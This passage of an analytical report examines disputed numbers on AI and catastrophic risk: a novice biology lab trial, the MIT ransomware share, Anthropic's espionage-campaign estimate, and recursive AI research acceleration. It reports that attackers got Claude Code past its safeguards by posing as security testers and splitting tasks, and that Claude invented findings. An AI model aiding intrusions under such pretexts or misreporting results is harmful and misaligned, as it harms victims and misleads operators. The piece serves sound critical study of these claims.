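Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to AI. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

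The scenario assumes a much larger gain, from 1% to 11% of graduates. If the trial's estimate applied to every group's success in the laboratory, and the number of people who try stayed the same, the risk model would give:

| Gain from AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Change in median deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74-fold | 0.11% | 520 fewer |
| 1.42-fold | 0.22% | 840 more |
| 2.62-fold | 0.40% | 3,200 more |

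This comparison is rough, because a gain on one task is different from a gain on the whole process, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 were well short of the scenario. The main result supports this, since even at the top of its range, about 17% of the AI group would have finished the core tasks, just over 10 percentage points more than the internet group.

The trial can't refute the scenario, which describes what would follow if a later model passed a demanding test. That test allows three months to make a virus from start to finish, while the trial's participants had eight weeks to do separate tasks. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and nobody had to hide. The trial was also too small to detect effects reliably at such low success rates. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the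 trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The results also don't show how much help a determined person could get from the same models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the AI more weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells. This may mean the models had little more to offer, or that beginners didn't know what to ask.

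Before the trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their predictions were about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group. Several inputs to the risk model come from the same kinds of forecasters answering similar questions. If those forecasters also overestimate what beginners can do in real life, the 1% baseline for STEM graduates is too high.

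Developers release new models faster than researchers can run such trials. Two came out during the final weeks of this one, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarises discussions among experts who see the same problem in the testing of advanced models generally, with a growing gap between what tests have shown and what the models can do in practice.

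### Objections to the scenario

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research then available and found many of the studies speculative or methodologically weak. It concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a reliable way to test it. Righetti's model provides such an account, since it names every step and puts a number on each. The novice trial is a first test of one step. The expected deaths depend heavily on how many people would attempt an attack, and that number remains largely a matter of judgement.

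Some of his reviewers doubted that such attackers would try. One pointed out that most past bioterrorists weren't trying to kill 10,000 people. Terrorist groups have had good reasons to avoid contagious weapons, which could kill their own supporters and are much harder to use than guns and bombs. He replied that a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect, and that a few extremists write approvingly about human extinction. Neither argument includes an estimate of how many such people would spend a month in a laboratory.

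Another reviewer expected the price of equipment and materials to limit the number of attackers, however good the AI's advice. The model already excludes people without enough money, but it doesn't account for whether those who have the money would spend it on an attempt that will probably fail.

The model assumes that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people whoever starts it, but one reviewer expected trained biologists to be able to cause hundreds of times more harm than STEM graduates. If so, the baseline is higher than the model's estimate, and AI that helps novices adds proportionally less to it. If an epidemic started by a PhD kills ten times as many people as one started by anyone else, the AI scenario raises expected deaths 2.7-fold instead of sevenfold. If it kills a hundred times as many, expected deaths rise only about twofold, almost entirely because AI is assumed to double the PhDs'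 own success rate.

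## Two disputed percentages: AI's share of ransomware and of an espionage campaign

Righetti published enough of his inputs for a reader to find a mislabelled row and correct for it. Two of the most widely repeated numbers about AI and hacking were published with much less of the underlying data. In 2025 a working paper from MIT attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to criminals who use AI. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Later that year Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in a Chinese espionage campaign. Most of the dispute over both percentages is about what was counted.

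### 2,272 attacks out of 2,811

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, counted 2,811 ransomware attacks and linked 2,272 of them to "AI-enabled" groups:

2,272 / 2,811 = 80.83%

Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at the security company Safe Security. The paper has no published dataset, but it includes a table of attacks by ten groups. The table's figures for 2024 add up to 2,811, of which 2,272 are for the eight groups described elsewhere in the paper as AI-enabled.

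| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as an AI user? | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page warning of AI-driven attacks to come in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
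| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Web page about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security company's research on the group's alleged use of AI |

The denominator therefore seems to be one year's attacks by ten groups, not all ransomware attacks. If all other groups together carried out as many attacks as these ten, the share would be 40%. The table's title also calls all ten groups "AI associated", which, taken literally, would make the share 100%.

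### Deciding which groups use AI

Siegel and colleagues never define an AI-enabled group. A sentence introducing their list of such groups, where a reader might expect a definition, is unfinished. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, understood them to be counting any group known to use AI for any purpose, and complained that they never explained how they knew a group used it.

The cited sources don't fill the gap. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, reports that none of the US government advisories mention AI. Those advisories are the sources given for four groups with 1,707 attacks between them, or three quarters of the numerator. The share changes a great deal depending on which groups qualify:

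| Groups counted as AI users | Share of the 2,811 attacks |
|---|---|
| All ten | 100% |
| The eight in the paper | 80.8% |
| The eight without LockBit | 51.8% |
| The eight without the four that rest on US government advisories | 20.1% |
| FunkSec only | 2.6% |

Two decimal places suggest great precision, yet reclassifying LockBit alone moves the result by 29 percentage points.

Some of the paper's examples treat ordinary criminal behaviour as a sign of AI. Siegel and colleagues say LockBit's software uses AI to choose when to strike, often at night or on weekends, and they cite the REvil group's matching of ransom demands to each victim's finances as another AI feature. A criminal could time attacks with a calendar and set ransoms from a company's published accounts, without using AI. Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher whose criticism drew the most attention, objected that REvil was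 operating before the current wave of generative AI and that none of the cited sources said the group used AI to set ransoms.

Even if a group is correctly labeled as using AI, that wouldn't justify counting all its attacks as AI-enabled. A group that once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note would be counted the same way as one that used AI to run every break-in. Suppose all eight groups did use AI, but only in one attack out of ten. The numerator would still include all 2,272 of their attacks, although AI played a part in only about 227, or 8% of all attacks in the dataset.

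### How the figure spread and what MIT did

The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. Siegel and colleagues attribute the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI" in the body of their paper, but write in their summary that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. An MIT Sloan blog post was then titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September, Sivesind (2025) told readers of a security news site in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar ran the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, implying that every attack by the two remaining groups was known to be free of AI.

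Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense". MIT Sloan then took it off its website and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. It also gave the blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine. Siegel said that he and his co-authors were working on a new version. He said the paper's main points were that criminals are using more AI in ransomware attacks, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. If researchers still had to find a way to measure AI use, the 80.83% figure can't have been a measurement of it.

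Safe Security also had a commercial interest in the result. Gooding points out that the company sells an AI-based system for estimating cyber risk, and that the paper urges companies to adopt AI to manage that risk and cites Safe Security's marketing. The MIT programme that published the paper is funded by companies that pay to take part. None of this shows that the number is wrong, but readers who saw MIT's name may have assumed that independent experts had reviewed it.

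### The critics' evidence

Beaumont and Hutchins both said they had monitored many of the listed groups and that those groups did not use AI. Beaumont also wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other professional investigators said the same. They know the field well, but they didn't say how many incidents they had examined or what they would have counted as a sign of AI, so readers can't estimate a percentage from their experience. If they had found no such signs in 300 randomly chosen incidents, for example, the true share of attacks with those signs would probably be below 1%.

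Investigators can usually see how intruders got in and what they ran, but not whether a chatbot wrote the email used to steal a password. This also limits the industry reports that Gooding cites against the paper. Verizon's 2025 report found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches, with stolen passwords and software flaws as the main ways in, and gave no evidence that AI was running the attacks. Those findings don't rule out AI, because criminals can use it to steal a password or exploit a flaw. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did describe criminals using AI for phishing, voice cloning and picking out valuable targets.

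Beaumont was also answering a narrower question, because an "AI ransomware" incident sounds like one in which AI runs the malware, while Siegel and colleagues seem to have counted any attack by a group that uses AI somehow. Most groups could use AI for something even if investigators almost never see AI-run ransomware. Some of the examples that Beaumont ridiculed also don't affect the percentage. He was right that Emotet, malware that the paper presents as AI-driven, had long been out of action, but Emotet isn't among the ten groups counted.

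### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

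People chose the targets. Claude then mapped their networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. It stopped for approval before exploiting a flaw, before using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and before the final theft of data.

Anthropic puts AI's share of the work at 80% to 90% but describes that work in different ways. The full report applies the percentage to "tactical operations" in one place and to "all tactical work" in another, and puts people's share at 10% to 20% of "total effort". The accompanying blog post applies it to "the campaign" and adds that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points. Fortune (2025) reported it as a share of the work done in the attack. These are different quantities, since "tactical work" may leave out planning, for example, which "the campaign" includes.

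The company says it based the estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", without giving a formula. The full report does break down two parts of the operation in enough detail to try some measures:

| Part of the operation | Claude's time | Human time | Claude's share of the time | Claude's share of the listed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 86% to 99% | 14 of 16 (88%) |
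| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 86% to 99% | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The shares of steps happen to match Anthropic's range, but nothing indicates that the company counted this way, and a more detailed list would give a different result. Counting only approvals to move to the next stage would put Claude's share at 0%, because people gave all of them.

The human share is harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, so it can't observe the hours the group spent building its attack software, choosing targets, using other tools or studying what it stole. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic's logs showed 90 hours of work by Claude and 10 by people, Claude's share would appear to be 90%. If the group also spent 100 hours on work done without Claude, the true share would be 90 / 200 = 45%.

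### Ninety per cent of the actions, 30% of the hours

Suppose a break-in takes 1,000 actions, and that a team of hackers would need 100 hours to do it without AI. With AI, the hours change as follows (all numbers invented):

| Type of work | Actions | Human hours without AI | Human hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning networks, testing passwords, sorting files | 900 | 40 | 10, to check the AI's results |
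| Choosing targets, building tools, deciding what to steal | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |

If the AI takes over everything in the first row, its share can be either of these:

by actions: 900 / 1,000 = 90%

by human hours saved: (100 − 70) / 100 = 30%

Both figures are correct, but they imply very different amounts of extra danger. With AI, the same team can carry out 100 / 70 = 1.4 times as many break-ins, because each one takes 70% of the hours it did before. If the 90% referred to hours, the team could carry out ten times as many. A risk model needs the number of attempts with and without AI, so the hours are far more useful for it than the actions.

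Counting actions also raises the AI's share when its actions achieve nothing. If the AI tries another 8,100 passwords and none of them work, its share of the actions rises to 99%, but it saves nobody any time. Anthropic says that Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A measure based on the number of requests could count such mistakes as work done by AI.

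Counting the hours saved would also miss some of the AI's value to the attackers, because Claude worked on several targets at once and a spy agency may care more about speed than about saving on wages. Anthropic says the AI's work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time", which suggests the saving was large, but it doesn't estimate the hours.

### What outsiders asked Anthropic for

Security companies that expose a hacking campaign often publish indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check their own systems for the same intruders. Anthropic published none. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer, according to a copy of its article on Digitpatrox. Anthropic says it informed the authorities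 and shared information with the affected organisations, so some outsiders may have seen more than the public has.

Indicators of compromise would help confirm that the campaign took place, but not AI's share of it. To check the 80% to 90% figure, an outsider would need a count of the requests to Claude, the number of those requests that a person typed, and an estimate of how long a sample of the tasks would have taken a skilled hacker. The company could probably release this information without naming a victim.

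Anthropic's strongest evidence for Claude's autonomy is the speed of the requests. Its blog post first reported thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is perhaps a thousand times slower. Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing each request, so it is good evidence of automation. But a simple script can also send several requests a second, so the rate is weak evidence of how much skilled work Claude replaced.

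The critics had no better data. Daniel Card, a security researcher, dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun was questioning Anthropic's motives, and he worked for a competitor. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the report, which recommends that security teams use AI for defence, because it sells such AI. But it also took some risk by announcing that spies had used its product to break into government agencies.

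Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else can. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asks why the models give these attackers "what they want 90% of the time". Anthropic's percentage is the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. Claude could do 90% of the work and still fail at most of it. The attackers breached only a handful of their roughly 30 targets.

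In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which makes it harder to doubt that AI agents can carry out such attacks. But those were newer models from another company, so the incident doesn't establish what share of the work Claude did ten months earlier.

### Checking a share of "AI involvement"

A reader can put the same questions to other percentages of this kind:

- **What is in the numerator?** It could be requests, hours, decisions or whole attacks.
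- **What is in the denominator?** Check whether it includes attacks by smaller groups, or work that the author had no way to see.
- **What is the classification rule?** Two people who apply it separately to the same incident should usually agree.
- **Who has the data?** If only the author does, nobody else can repeat the count.
- **Who gains from a high number?** An interest doesn't refute a figure, but it makes the other answers more important.

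A more careful study of ransomware would randomly sample attacks by groups of every size, decide in advance what counts as using AI, and include a category for attacks where nobody can tell. Suppose that out of 200 attacks, 20 show clear signs of AI, such as a chatbot's leftover comments in the code. In another 40, leaked messages between the criminals show that they didn't use AI. Investigators can't classify the remaining 140, so AI's share is between 20 / 200 = 10% and 160 / 200 = 80%. Examining more attacks of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range much, because most would be just as hard to classify. Investigators would need better evidence about each attack, such as the gangs' chat logs or the AI companies' records of what the criminals asked for.

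## Whether automated AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, and some researchers expect progress to keep accelerating as each model produces a better successor faster than the last. The research group Forethought describes the hypothesized trigger as an AI system that can handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the results.

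Much of the evidence measures the share of work done by AI, like Anthropic's figure for the espionage campaign. In September 2026 the company said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Such a share can't show whether the acceleration will sustain itself, because that depends on how much a better model speeds up research and how quickly the research gets harder.

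### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Better models help researchers find better training methods, which produce better models. Economists describe these methods by their algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method produces an equally capable model with half the computing power.

Suppose each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. A laboratory with a fixed number of people and chips needs 12 months for the first doubling, so without AI it would need 24 for the second. With AI, each doubling also yields a better model, which raises the laboratory's research output. Two invented cases:

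| | Output rises 1.5-fold per doubling | Output rises 2.5-fold per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 9.6 months |
| Third | 21 months | 7.7 months |
| Fourth | 28 months | 6.1 months |

In the first case, progress slows down even though AI helps a great deal. In the second, progress keeps accelerating, and in theory an infinite number of doublings would fit into five years, though a real laboratory would run out of some resource first.

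Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the general condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs:

return to research × research gain × capability gain > 1

- **Return to research** is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort, which combines people, chips for experiments and AI systems working as researchers. In the table it is 1.
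- **Research gain** is the proportional rise in research effort when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- **Capability gain** is the number of index points that better methods add. Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold rise in efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling.

With a research gain of 9%, the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59 and the loop fades, as in the first column, while a gain of 20% raises the product to 1.3 and the loop sustains itself. Full automation doesn't guarantee a product above 1, because a laboratory run entirely by AI would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its AI improved.

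### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research from two growth rates. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did research effort, so the return is about 1. The loop then sustains itself if:

research gain > 1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

They round this to 15% more research effort per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

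Nobody has measured the research gain directly. As a rough substitute, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that AI had made them about four times as productive:

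4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point

The 9% figure is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they think the loops are strengthening. The figure is an average over all 16 points, and recent models have probably added more per point than early ones did.

The threshold depends on how fast efficiency really grows, and the estimates they cite differ widely. Keeping their other inputs:

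| Yearly growth in efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (the largest runs) | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With tenfold growth, a 9% research gain would be enough, which would reverse the conclusion. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

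The 9% is also probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their own speed-up, and the engineers' work is only one part of research effort. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour is weighted by that share, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 4^(1/3) = 1.6-fold over the 16 points, or 3% per point.

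### A loop five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay from September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases the figure on a model of the loop that uses what he considers the best current data, and he argues that each improvement in AI yields less extra research than the one before.

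If labour is only a third of research effort, Cunningham and colleagues' inputs give a similar gap, with a research gain of 3% that is about five times too small to sustain the acceleration. If AI made engineers only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be 1.4% per point, or about eleven times too small.

Naam also points to how little research AI completes alone. According to OpenAI's records, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Based on benchmarks, he had expected GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models, to succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ.

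An agent that succeeds at 86% of 15-minute tasks would rarely get through a full day of them without help. An eight-hour day holds 32 such tasks, and if the agent's failures are independent, it completes all of them 0.86^32 = 0.8% of the time. On an average day, a person would have to step in four or five times. Such an agent would still be very useful to a researcher, but it is far from able to run a project for weeks. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes would do better than this estimate.

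### What a share of the work is worth

If AI takes over part of a job and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (share left to people + share done by AI / AI's speed advantage)

| AI's share of the original working time | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
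| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Under Amdahl's law, the work that isn't automated limits the overall speedup. Even if Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly, the company would work only about a third faster. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few per cent of the work.

Anthropic's 26%, however, is a rating by the company's own models of how much of the work Claude led, not a share of working time. A task that Claude leads may still take up much of a researcher's day, or hardly any of it. People also supervised the work Claude led, and Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks in Anthropic's graph but completed none autonomously.

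Faster coding speeds up only part of an engineer's job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If writing code once took half of an engineer's time and is now eight times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

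Thomas Kwa of METR points out that a strict bottleneck elsewhere in the job would limit even the amount of code engineers produce. If every piece of code needed as much planning and review time as before, and those steps took up half of the job, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now produce a lot of code that wasn't worth the time it used to take.

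### Twice the pace

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, but on 10 November 2026 it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had reported, with some uncertainty, that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

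METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides outside evidence. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. They are confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

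Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Automated research can double the pace of progress without sustaining its own acceleration. Suppose the feedback loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself, so that each gain leads to another half as large. Then each improvement that comes from hiring people or buying chips eventually yields 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times as much progress as it would alone. The laboratory progresses twice as fast for as long as these inputs keep growing at their old rate, and slows down when they stop growing.

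The same sum turns METR's estimates into a strength for the loop, where 1 means self-sustaining. For the main estimate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI speeds progress up 1.72-fold:

1 − 1/1.72 = 0.42

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up due to AI, at 80% | Strength of the loop | Times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.08 | 0.07 | 13.5 |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 1.32 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
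| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 2.52 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

Cunningham and colleagues' 9% corresponds to a strength of just under 0.6, near the bottom of the table. If Naam measures strength in the same way, his estimate corresponds to 0.1 to 0.2, and AI should be speeding up progress by at most 25%. METR's main estimate is hard to reconcile with that limit, but its lower estimates are not. The calculation assumes the pace of progress has had time to settle. If the loop has strengthened only recently, its full effect hasn't shown up yet, and the loop is stronger than the calculation suggests.

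### Why the loop may soon be strong enough

Naam's essay argued, among other things, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that this was a defensible reading of the public models, apart from a jump at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. He cites estimates of the acceleration that rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then to METR's 1.9 within roughly six weeks. Part of that rise comes from adding new models to the data, so the pace itself didn't necessarily rise by a quarter in that time.

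In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Dwarkesh Patel, who made the camera estimate, gives a reason to expect much more. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 one had reportedly solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI will improve similarly at AI research because computers can check many results there too, which lets a model practise thousands of times. He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and can work around the clock. Compared with someone who works 40 hours a week, it would do 10 × 168 / 40 = 42 times as much work, close to his figure of roughly 50.

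This is the strongest argument for an imminent runaway loop, because it explains how the hardest input to measure could change suddenly. A research gain averaged over two years is weak evidence of what would happen once a model could do the tasks that still require people. By Amdahl's law, going from 90% to 99% automation speeds up research far more than going from nothing to 26%. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

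The companies' spending on AI for their own research is also rising fast. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less.

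In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the research gain equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how far better models can substitute for more AI researchers. An older study implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up at least 51% of research spending for the gain to reach the threshold of 0.154. At 0.15, even 100% would fall just short. No company publishes its share.

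### Chips, data and hard problems

An AI researcher that does 42 times as much work as a person still has to wait for its experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a laboratory has only enough chips to test ten ideas a day, an AI that proposes a thousand helps only if the ten chosen for testing are better than they would otherwise have been.

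Training compute may also be a limit, because some of the best methods found so far help mainly in very large training runs. If a company stopped adding chips, its new methods might no longer make much difference. More revenue would pay for more chips, which creates another feedback loop, but data centres take time to build and local opposition can block them. Protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

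Data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. This is harder for work that nobody can grade quickly, such as deciding which research direction is worth a year of work. Automated AI research might therefore accelerate progress on benchmarks while other abilities improve more slowly. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it can't rule this out.

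AI may take the easy improvements and then stall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but gets only the low-hanging ones. METR ran a related test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, mostly because many ideas failed. The Decoder reports that METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on an already highly optimised version. At the human price, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, but the agents made only small contributions.

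The reports from the companies' own staff are the weakest evidence. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model told METR in interviews and informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In May, METR had objected to the small sample and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and warned that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

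A twelvefold speed-up is also about what the 15% threshold would require over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. But the new internal model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, and the employees were describing their own work, not Anthropic's research as a whole. If AI made half of the research 12 times faster and did not speed up the other half, the total speed-up would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8, which is close to METR's estimate of the pace, so both figures may be roughly right.

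Outsiders can't check much of this and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by exactly how much. He defends the redactions by saying the details would show competitors how to go faster, which is a reasonable worry.

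### The trial that would decide

The most useful measurement would be of the research gain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same number of people and chips, and compare how much each group improves algorithmic efficiency. Counting lines of code or asking the teams how productive they felt would not measure the gain adequately.

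Suppose the two models are five index points apart, and that research output rises in proportion to research effort:

| Research gain per point | Output with the newer model, compared with the older |
|---|---|
| 3% (labour only a third of effort) | 1.2 times |
| 9% (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.5 times |
| 15.4% (the threshold) | 2.2 times |

The company would need many teams, because a single lucky discovery could determine the result of a small trial. It would have to keep its best model from some of its researchers for months. It would also have to repeat the trial with later models, since the research gain seems to be rising.

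The company would also have to disclose how fast its algorithmic efficiency and research effort are growing, because these growth rates determine the threshold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort threefold, the loop sustains itself once the teams with the newer model produce 1.4 times the output of the others, so a result of 1.5 would mean that it already does.
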